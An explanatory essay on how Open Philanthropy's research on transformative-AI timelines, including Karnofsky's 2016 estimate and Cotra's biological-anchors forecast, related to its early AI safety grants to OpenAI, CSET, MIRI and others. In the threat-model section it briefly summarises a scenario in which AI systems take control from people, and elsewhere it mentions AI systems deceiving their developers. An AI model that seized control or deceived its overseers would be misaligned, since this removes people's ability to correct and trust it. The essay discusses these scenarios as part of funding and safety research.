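# How Open Philanthropy's research on AI timelines and risk affected its AI grants

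## Open Philanthropy, its research reports and its grants

Open Philanthropy is an American organisation that advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the organisation had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria, farm animal welfare, housing policy and, since 2015, the safety of advanced AI.

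From 2019 its researchers also worked on long reports about when AI might transform society, how quickly, and how dangerous that might be. The first appeared in 2020. Open Philanthropy's leaders expected this research to help them divide the money, and AI later became one of their largest causes. But they had already made AI a priority in 2016, before they had any such reports, and AI itself changed a great deal in the meantime, so the research did not necessarily cause the growth in AI grants.

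### The organisation and its main donor

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for proven, cheap ways to help the world's poorest people. According to GiveWell (2017), the project began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became an independent organisation in June 2017. Holden Karnofsky co-founded it, ran it for years as chief executive and left in April 2024. Alexander Berger is the current chief executive.

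Open Philanthropy is also independent of Good Ventures, though for most of its history the separation was hard to see from outside. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, while Tuna and Moskovitz decide how to divide their capital. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) attributed the separation to a long-standing ambition to work with many donors, but little came of that ambition for a decade. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) describes the early arrangement as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures. In 2024 other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put outside giving over roughly two years at more than $300 million, most of it for global health, so the money for the AI grants still comes mainly from Good Ventures.

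Open Philanthropy changed its name partly because many people treated "Open Philanthropy" and "Good Ventures" as synonyms, and its leadership wanted a name that would suit an adviser to many donors. At the same time, it turned its programmes into funds that other donors can join.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chooses causes that are important (they affect many individuals deeply), neglected (they get little money or attention from others for their size) and tractable (a funder could achieve something). It illustrates these tests with lead poisoning, which contributes to about a million deaths a year and used to attract only $10–15 million of philanthropy annually. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Nobody can apply the tests to AI with figures like these, because its importance as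 a cause depends on machines that do not exist yet. A funder therefore needs some kind of forecast to judge it.

### Dividing money between worldviews

How much a funder should spend on AI and how much on malaria depends on its values as well as its forecasts. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) illustrates this with chickens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, which fights malaria, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, the equivalent of one year of hen life costs about one cent. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should then think the campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective as the malaria charity. Someone who values it a hundredth as much should still think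 them 100 times as cost-effective, and someone who thinks chickens do not suffer in a way that matters should think them worthless. Almost no plausible set of values would make the two about equally cost-effective.

Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs about morality, facts and method that favours one kind of giving over others. Open Philanthropy's policy, worldview diversification, is to put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible instead of putting it all behind its best guess.

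The case for the policy depends heavily on diminishing returns. Karnofsky roughly guessed that, at this scale, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much in a cause such as AI risk. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard budget does 5 units of good under the best of them and 1 unit under each of the others. Spending ten budgets on the best then does 10 units of good, while spending one on each does 14. Karnofsky granted that the argument fails if the opportunities under one worldview are thousands of times better, as some people believe about the long-run future. He also made an argument from fairness, which Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* illustrates with friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to split the winnings.

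In January 2018 Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a tentative plan for dividing its capital into "buckets". One bucket was for grants that improve the long-run future, and it would probably get at least half of the capital. Others were for helping people, or people and animals, in the nearer term. The plan also set aside about 10% for what Open Philanthropy called straightforward charity. The long-run bucket was the origin of the longtermist portfolio, which consists of grants to reduce risks from AI and pandemics and to support people who work on such problems. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, and this work falls under the one called global catastrophic risk.

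Under that plan, a forecast about AI could move money between buckets without anyone's values changing. Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as people who agree that the long-run bucket will get more than its original share if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century proves higher than one level, and less if it proves lower than another. He thought that if Open Philanthropy was right about AI, the present was somewhat unusual in the chances it offered to affect the distant future.

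### What the forecasts were about

The central concept is transformative AI, which *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gave several ways to qualify, such as AI that could do, for about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. The AI does not have to be conscious or able to do everything a person can. Readers tended to imagine something too small, and Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* tried to correct this with six historical measures of human power and well-being. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

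A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives, so people who share a median can still disagree sharply about the next ten years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known timeline in a 2020 draft report. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), by her colleague Tom Davidson, summarizes it as about a 50% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

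Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating human work to far exceeding it. According to Open Philanthropy's October 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI, Davidson defined its length as the time between AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. If AI reached 20% in 2030 and 100% in 2033, takeoff by this measure would have lasted three years.

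A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The same guide includes one that Cotra published in 2022. In it, companies race to train the most powerful systems they can, using the most straightforward methods available and taking no specific countermeasures, and AI systems more likely than not take control from people. The steps matter to a funder as much as the outcome, because a grant might interrupt the sequence at any of them.

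### What a worldview investigation was for

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new research function, provisionally named "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable views that played a key role in the organisation's choice of causes, such as the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. They would then study the arguments for and against each view intensively and write them up so that outsiders could understand and challenge them. Karnofsky wrote that changing Open Philanthropy's mind, or the minds of people who disagreed with it, would be a major benefit.

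The investigators were to examine views that Open Philanthropy already held and acted on, so if they found a view sound, the natural response was to keep acting on it.

A year later Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, repeated the plan and admitted that the work had been "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions spanned many fields and didn't fit the methods of any one field, so researchers had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any. The team had narrowed its initial questions about AI risk to one, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within the next couple of decades. Three write-ups were at a late stage, though Karnofsky warned that even the finished versions might not be ready for the public.

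It is unclear whose beliefs these reports were testing, because Open Philanthropy's statements about its views on AI are not quite consistent. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft referred to "the worldview that informs our AI-related grantmaking" and gave prizes to the best challenges to it. But the guide of October 2024 has a disclaimer that no "institutional view" on AI exists and that programme staff often disagree. Both may be loosely true if most staff share a broad outlook but differ over the particulars. A report could therefore persuade one grantmaker and not another.

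### Four decisions that research could change

The review of 2019 gives the plainest account of which decisions the research was meant to inform. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy needed three plans, one for dividing capital between long-term and near-term giving, one for choosing long-term causes, and one for choosing near-term causes. He considered the worldview investigations "crucial" to the first two, and assigned near-term causes to a separate team under Berger.

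A strong case for transformative AI within decades would support giving the longtermist portfolio a larger share of Open Philanthropy's funding, through the imagined bargain between worldviews. But the case for long-term giving also depends on how much moral weight one gives to people who would otherwise never exist, which no forecast of AI progress can determine.

How Open Philanthropy divides its portfolio among AI, pandemic preparedness and other work is much more closely linked to forecasts. Davidson wrote that the larger AI's impact on society, and the sooner it comes, the stronger the case for working on it. The full version of the same study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), adds that even a rough working timeline "helps us prioritize between our cause areas". Open Philanthropy was still working on how to compare its AI and biosecurity grants years later,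 when Schukraft described projects that would help.

Research could also change the spending pace, the share of available capital that the funder gives away each year. Funders like Open Philanthropy compare a possible grant with the "last dollar", the least valuable grant they expect ever to make. If the grant is better than the last dollar, they make it; otherwise they save the money. Timelines affect this choice because money saved until 2045 cannot make a system built in 2035 safer. Karnofsky reported that in 2018 the organisation chose to hold more money in reserve while it looked for clarity about its priorities. By March 2025, Berger was calling it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster, given that timelines seemed to have shortened. He added that much would depend on finding projects that could use the money well and quickly.

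Finally, the research could affect the choice of individual grants. A threat model in which AI systems deceive their developers makes research on detecting deception look valuable. A short timeline counts against a project that needs fifteen years to produce results. This influence would be the hardest to see from outside, because under Open Philanthropy's 2018 framework the leadership sets a fairly stable budget for each cause and leaves most choices of grants to specialist staff. A report would have to influence grants through those specialists' beliefs.

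### What would count as influence

Good evidence that a report influenced a decision would show that the decision came after the report (or at least after its authors had shared their conclusions with colleagues), that the decision-makers cited the report as a reason, and that they would probably have decided differently without it. Timing alone is weak evidence, because nearly every measure of AI activity rose in these years. A citation adds some evidence, but people also cite research that agrees with what they had already decided.

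The most important question is what a funder would have done without a given belief or report, and funders seldom write down the answer. Karnofsky did once, in the 2016 post that defined transformative AI. He gave at least a 10% chance of its arrival within 20 years, and wrote that without this view AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. He had formed this view from what he described as a large number of undocumented conversations, more than two years before the worldview investigations began.

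There is less evidence that the later reports affected grants, partly because any effect would be hard to detect. Colleagues read drafts long before publication, so a report could have had an effect well before its publication date. Open Philanthropy deliberately spreads large budget changes over several years, which makes it harder to link a finding to a sum of money. A report that confirmed the existing view may also have prevented a cut that nobody outside the organization heard about.

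The organisation has also published less about its reasoning as it has grown. It once posted notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, a practice that Coefficient Giving says "didn't scale well". Its grants database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, and Berger warned in 2025 that it gave an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's overall grantmaking. He also cautioned that the spread of grants across causes should not be read as what the leadership would recommend without constraints, because donors have their own preferences and limits. Since the renaming, each fund has shown its own featured grants in place of the central database.

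## 2015–2018: AI becomes a funding priority before the research

Karnofsky first met people who worried about advanced AI in 2007, the year GiveWell began, and for several years he was not persuaded that their work deserved money. In September 2016, he announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had changed his view, and he gave the details in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

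Many of the people Karnofsky met supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that at first mainly publicised the risks of advanced AI and shifted its focus to technical research in 2013. He found the topic fascinating and could follow the basic logic, but he held back because almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that qualified people would be studying any important question, so if computer scientists ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to write down. He guessed that the counterargument was that future AI would be a tool that people consult rather than an agent that chooses actions to reach a goal.

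He gave up this assumption over about two years. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning, and gathered that their colleagues had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk and were mostly uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. Karnofsky had skimmed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and had expected the field to ignore or pan it because its message was so close to MIRI's, but it won a good deal of praise. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the problem of giving a machine goals that match human values. Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his tool argument. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 finally convinced him that the assumption was wrong.

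Almost none of this was about when transformative AI might arrive. By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the risk was real, but he still didn't know whether it was a good cause for Open Philanthropy, partly because the new attention might mean it was no longer neglected. He didn't significantly change his mind about timelines until later in 2015, and he listed that change among the developments that made the cause even more appealing.

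### The 2015 cause report

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* was a "shallow investigation", a brief look at a subject to decide whether it deserves more research. To estimate when advanced AI might arrive, the staff relied mainly on surveys by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which many AI researchers said there was a substantial probability that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. The staff had not vetted those answers and were unsure how much weight to give them.

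They also guessed that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away. If so, people closer to the event might do the important work anyway, making early efforts redundant. They answered that a research field takes years to mature, so starting one could be worthwhile even if advanced AI were decades off. The first question they listed for further investigation was whether anyone could get a better sense of how imminent advanced AI was.

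The field was tiny. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, had just opened a call for proposals with money from Elon Musk and received about 300 applications for nearly $100 million in total. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute planned to award only about $6 million in that round. Open Philanthropy worked closely with the institute on the proposals and then contributed its own money, making its first grant for AI safety.

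### The decision of May 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. He called this a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was making on its other causes, though it consisted mainly of senior staff time. He saw few projects ready for funding and thought it could be a long while before the organisation recommended large amounts of giving. He promised a formal review after about a year.

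Karnofsky argued for the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using the organisation's usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. The case for importance depended heavily on the forecast. He thought the stakes were high enough to make even a 10% chance of the problem becoming relevant within 20 years important. He chose 20 years because philanthropy often works by helping fields and institutions grow, which is slow enough that he thought a funder should treat even a deadline two decades away as urgent.

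The case that AI risk was neglected depended little on when advanced AI would arrive. A few organisations worked on the risks, most of them tied to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large as Musk, who had moved on to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI laboratory.

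Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought that the methods behind transformative AI would differ so much from existing ones that early technical work would be useless. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, only the first of which depended on a fairly short timeline. First, if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, that objection carried less weight in the scenario he cared about most. Second, conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was plenty worth doing "regardless of how long it will be" until transformative AI.

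Karnofsky also tried to find people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy had requested 35 conversations with AI researchers it did not already know well, and had held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. He still listed an "echo chamber" among his reservations, because his closest advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views.

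### What the 10% estimate rested on

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would find at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and highly confident that it would find at least a 1% chance. He drew on surveys, trends, recent progress in deep learning (training large artificial neural networks on data) and the judgement of a few advisers, and he trusted these to very different degrees.

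The survey he considered most useful, also by Müller and Bostrom, asked researchers when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he thought most respondents were answering off the cuff. The dates could be too early, because people who enjoy such questions may be unusually optimistic about the technology, or too late, because respondents may have overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field.

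Karnofsky learned even less from trends. The most relevant one concerned when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. He took Muehlhauser's review to suggest that this might already have happened, or had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years. But enough processing power does not by itself make a computer intelligent, so he gave the trend little weight.

Recent results in deep learning mattered more. The best system's error rate on a standard image recognition test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another system, without special tuning for each game, had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people. Karnofsky was impressed that one fairly simple method had worked in so many areas.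 Transformative AI is probably far away if progress depends on thousands of specialised insights, but he thought that one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope might be enough if it depends on broad methods like this one.

To judge which was more likely, he relied on three friends, the early-career AI researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other junior researchers were compiling a private list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that nobody had yet reproduced in machines. The list did not look especially long, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the six researchers' subjective views suggested a probability of 10% or greater.

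This is thin evidence by the standards of published research. It came from six people, several of them Karnofsky's friends, working from a document that outsiders could not read. Karnofsky didn't expect his post to convince anyone who lacked access to the same conversations, but he said he could have assigned a much lower probability if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds. He also didn't use 10% as a default for anything uncertain, since he gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

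In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate had felt very bold in 2016, and that some of the organisation's early views on AI progress now seemed accurate or even conservative.

### The first large grants

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced on 29 August 2016 that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch it at Berkeley under Russell. Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work several times before, but began more concrete talks about a new centre only after making AI a major priority that year. Of the early grants, this one has the clearest link to the May decision. Staff justified it as field-building and did not mention a date for transformative AI. They argued that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps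 build careers in it.

MIRI received $500,000 in the same month, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it after an unusually long review. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics assessed MIRI's papers, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research agenda. The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers also strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. A belief about timing was therefore one of several reasons for the small award in 2016. Open Philanthropy later renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

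Open Philanthropy made its most explicit argument from timelines when it justified funding OpenAI. In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy 2017), and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The staff expected most of the benefit to come from partnering with OpenAI and having the chance to influence its approach to safety. To explain why the grant was so much larger than earlier ones, they wrote that AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came within 20 years. In that case, they thought, OpenAI was fairly likely to be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that only studied risk.

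Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose judgement had shaped the 10% estimate. The forecast and the grant it supported therefore came partly from the same small group of people, though this doesn't show that either was a mistake.

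The largest early grant went to a new think tank in Washington. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it awarded $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch the centre (CSET) under Jason Matheny, former director of the US intelligence services' research agency. Karnofsky counted the grant in the organisation's review of 2018. The staff argued that if AI research kept progressing quickly, governments would face more demands to act and officials would need good advice, but they gave no probability or date. They noted that even with this grant, annual giving on AI risk remained smaller than giving on global health or scientific research.

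Smaller awards included just under $2 million for the Future of Humanity Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017) and $32,000 for AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI risk (Open Philanthropy, *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017). Another $25,000 went to the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning, which rewards clear explanations (Open Philanthropy, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support*). Grants for 2019 added about $2.7 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*) and $200,000 for UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*).

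The table below totals these awards, using the amounts and dates on the two organisations' grant pages. It stops at the end of 2019 because the first timeline report appeared in 2020, and it counts each multi-year grant in full on the date of the award.

| Grantee | Awarded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | August 2016 | $5,555,550 |
| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 |
| AI Impacts | December 2016 | $32,000 |
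| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | March 2017 | $1,995,425 |
| Distill Prize | March 2017 | $25,000 |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3,750,000 |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 |
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | November 2019 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | | **$99,710,475** |

The true total is higher because the table leaves out the 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy's fellowships for AI researchers, its support for the research organisation Ought, money it gave to the Berkeley centre through another nonprofit, and any grants it made in 2020 before the first report. Even without these, Open Philanthropy had committed at least $100 million, to the nearest million, before it published any timeline report. Two decisions, to fund OpenAI and CSET, account for about 85% of that amount.

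### The plan to give long-term causes more than half

*Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) set out the plan to put probably at least half of the capital into work on the long-run future. The post appeared on 28 January, ten months after the OpenAI grant and almost a year before the CSET grant. Open Philanthropy expected to expand its work on global catastrophic risks significantly, while its work on criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and scientific research would continue without necessarily growing much.

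Karnofsky favoured long-term causes despite doubts about the moral case for them. He still felt intuitively that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than raising the chance that many happy people exist in the future. But he thought there was a substantial chance, easily over 10%, that he would eventually change his mind, in which case the stakes would be enormous. Another reason to favour the work was that other philanthropists largely neglected it.

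The case for long-term causes partly assumed that Open Philanthropy's existing views on transformative AI were correct, and Karnofsky cited no new evidence for them. He named studies of population ethics, the possible size of future generations and the moral status of animals as useful for dividing the money, but no studies of AI timelines. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* said it could take many years to reach reasonably detailed and solid expectations about allocations.

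### Whether the funding depended on timeline research

These dates show that no published report caused the 2016 decision or the grants in the table. (Unpublished drafts existed by the end of 2019, but the OpenAI grant was almost three years old by then.) The dates don't show that Open Philanthropy's AI funding did not depend on timeline research, because a decision can depend on a belief long before anyone writes a proper report about it.

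The 2016 estimate came from informal timeline research. Over about a year, Karnofsky and his colleagues had read the surveys, reviewed past predictions, convened researchers and asked them for probabilities. By Karnofsky's account, AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes without that estimate, but a lower priority. The forecast therefore seems to have mattered mainly in making AI a top priority, rather than in the decision to have an AI programme at all.

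Later research could also have undone the commitment. When Open Philanthropy began its worldview investigations, it chose to test whether transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036, which is the 2016 claim with the date filled in. How bad would the answer have had to be for AI to lose its place? A simple model helps here. Suppose that the value of an extra dollar in a cause is

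value = probability × stakes × tractability ÷ crowdedness

where probability is the chance that the problem becomes real within 20 years, stakes is how much harm it could do, tractability is how far a given effort reduces that harm, and crowdedness is the amount of work already going on. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, and nobody at Open Philanthropy used them. Give AI a probability of 10%, stakes of 1,000, tractability of 1 and crowdedness of 2. Its value is 0.10 × 1,000 × 1 ÷ 2 = 50. Give a rival cause a probability of 50%, stakes of 100, tractability of 2 and crowdedness of 10. Its value is 0.50 × 100 × 2 ÷ 10 = 10.

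| Probability of transformative AI within 20 years | Value of AI work | Compared with the rival (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75 | 7.5 times |
| 10% | 50 | 5 times |
| 5% | 25 | 2.5 times |
| 2% | 10 | equal |
| 1% | 5 | half |

In this model, the probability would have to fall from 10% to 2% for the two causes to tie. Raising it to 15% makes AI look better still but doesn't change which cause a funder would rank first. A higher probability could affect the size of the budget. At 10%, AI work could become five times as crowded before its value dropped to the rival's, and at 15% it could become seven and a half times as crowded. But that limit matters only to a funder with enough good projects to approach it, and in 2016 Karnofsky was short of both projects and staff time.

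In this example the two causes tie at a probability of 2%, which lies between Karnofsky's two figures. He was highly confident that the probability was at least 1%, but at 1% AI ranks below the rival cause. AI's high priority would therefore have depended on the probability being higher in the range from 1% to 10%, where he claimed only moderate confidence and where a careful report could have been most useful. This result depends on the invented stakes. If they were ten times larger, the causes would tie at 0.2%, and AI would stay ahead even at 1%.

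The model probably exaggerates how much a low estimate would have hurt. It assigns no value to grants if AI arrives after 20 years, whereas Open Philanthropy thought that building a field early could help even then. The organisation also preferred to stay in causes where it had built up staff and knowledge. Karnofsky expected a thorough investigation to support his figure of at least 10%, so he presumably thought a reversal unlikely.

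A report that found transformative AI very unlikely by 2036 could have reduced renewals and new grants, but it would have come too late to recover much of the early money. The OpenAI grant's three years ended in early 2020, before or around the time the first report appeared, though the commitment to CSET ran for several more years.

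## 2018–2023: What the reports estimated and what each number could decide

By the end of 2019, Open Philanthropy's researchers had narrowed their questions about AI risk to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. Karnofsky explained that they had revised their expectations of how long each investigation would take.

The organisation's closest example of a finished, public investigation was a report on moral patienthood, the question of which beings matter morally for their own sake. Researchers on both that report and the AI work constantly had to judge which sub-questions to study thoroughly and which to skim. Karnofsky found it very hard to hire people for this. The team added one person that year, Tom Davidson.

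A year later, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed three public reports on timing. Davidson's study of explosive growth and David Roodman's model of economic history addressed a related question, how fast the world economy might grow. The team's next task was to assess what risks transformative AI might pose and what they meant for current priorities. The team therefore studied timing before danger, and Davidson's report on takeoff came last, in 2023. That order suited a funder deciding how high to rank AI among its causes, but was less useful to a grantmaker choosing between two research proposals, who needs to know what might go wrong.

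### How much computation a brain performs

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, if it had the right software. Each FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. The timeline work used this estimate as its starting point.

He used four methods, one of which was to count signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. That makes about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to imitate them all. The other three methods considered how much computation it takes to copy the work of small parts of the nervous system, such as the retina; the physical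 limits on a machine that uses as little energy as a brain; and how much information brain cells can pass to each other.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was probably enough to match the human brain at tasks, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. A funder can't decide much from these estimates alone, because Carlsmith did not forecast when anyone would write the right software. He also drew no conclusions about grants.

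### Biological anchors: the cost of training

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) used the brain estimate to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) might be developed. She took quantities from nature, such as the computation a brain performs, as rough guides ("anchors") to how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She then estimated when somebody would be able to afford that much.

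In a public question session in early 2021, Ajeya Cotra recalled picking up the report's basic argument from Karnofsky and technical advisers in the years after 2016. The argument was that if a model the size of a brain could be transformative, training one would become affordable within a couple of decades. She found the analogy with the brain appealing, but when she began to examine it properly in 2019, she at first became more sceptical. The report was a serious test of the argument but not a fully independent one, since it grew out of discussions with Amodei and Christiano, both advisers to Open Philanthropy. Cotra stressed that the conclusions were her own.

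Cotra estimated the cost of training with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs for each second of its own experience. She put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the less sophisticated designs of 2020. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She estimated it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs, and experiments with language models suggested that α was about 0.8.

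Cotra was most uncertain about H, the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a model needs, on average, before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. A model that answers customers' phone calls might wait a few minutes, though Cotra thought it could learn much of what it needed from faster feedback. A model that must learn how to master new skills, as a person does over months, may need months of experience for each example. She considered values from one second to several years plausible.

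This uncertainty alone moves the median compute requirement from about 10³¹ FLOP to about 10³⁸. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, even the lower figure is enough for 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. If a typical example lasts 32 seconds, that is about 31 trillion examples.

Cotra divided her probability among six hypotheses about how much computation training would take and the possibility that it would take more than any of them predicted. She also assumed that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed over time, up to a limit.

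| Hypothesis | What it assumes about training | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cost halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Data in proportion to the size of the human genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
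| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% | – | – | – |

The weights are mostly judgement, though Cotra did have some evidence against the smallest amounts of computation. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of roughly $1 million, to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra reasoned that if so little computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already, so she ruled out anything below that level and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She was willing to defend 25% for "none of these" but could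 not see how anyone would defend 50%, because machines had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution had used.

### When somebody could afford it

To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra forecast how much computation the largest training run could use each year. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the output of the largest economy.

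Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than the available measurements suggested. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a halving time of two to three and a half years because researchers could work directly on improving results on an image benchmark, but could not yet do so for a transformative model.

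The calculation for 2035 shows how these pieces combine into a probability. By then the largest run would cost $32 billion, which is $1 billion doubled five times. At about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it could use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the short-horizon median 32-fold, from 10³¹ to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest run would fall a little short of that median, so it would be large enough under somewhat less than half of the short-horizon distribution. If that share is 45%, the hypothesis, which has a weight of 20%, contributes 0.20 × 0.45, or 9 percentage points. The run would also be large enough under most of the lifetime distribution, which adds between 4 and 5 points. A run at the medium-horizon median would still cost about 800 times as much as the largest run, and the other hypotheses would add little. The total is roughly 14%.

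If the largest economy produces $50 trillion a year in 2050, 1% of that is $500 billion, which would buy about 2 × 10³² FLOP. The median requirement under the medium-horizon hypothesis would by then have fallen to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, well below that amount. This hypothesis has the largest weight, so the total probability passes 50% at around this date.

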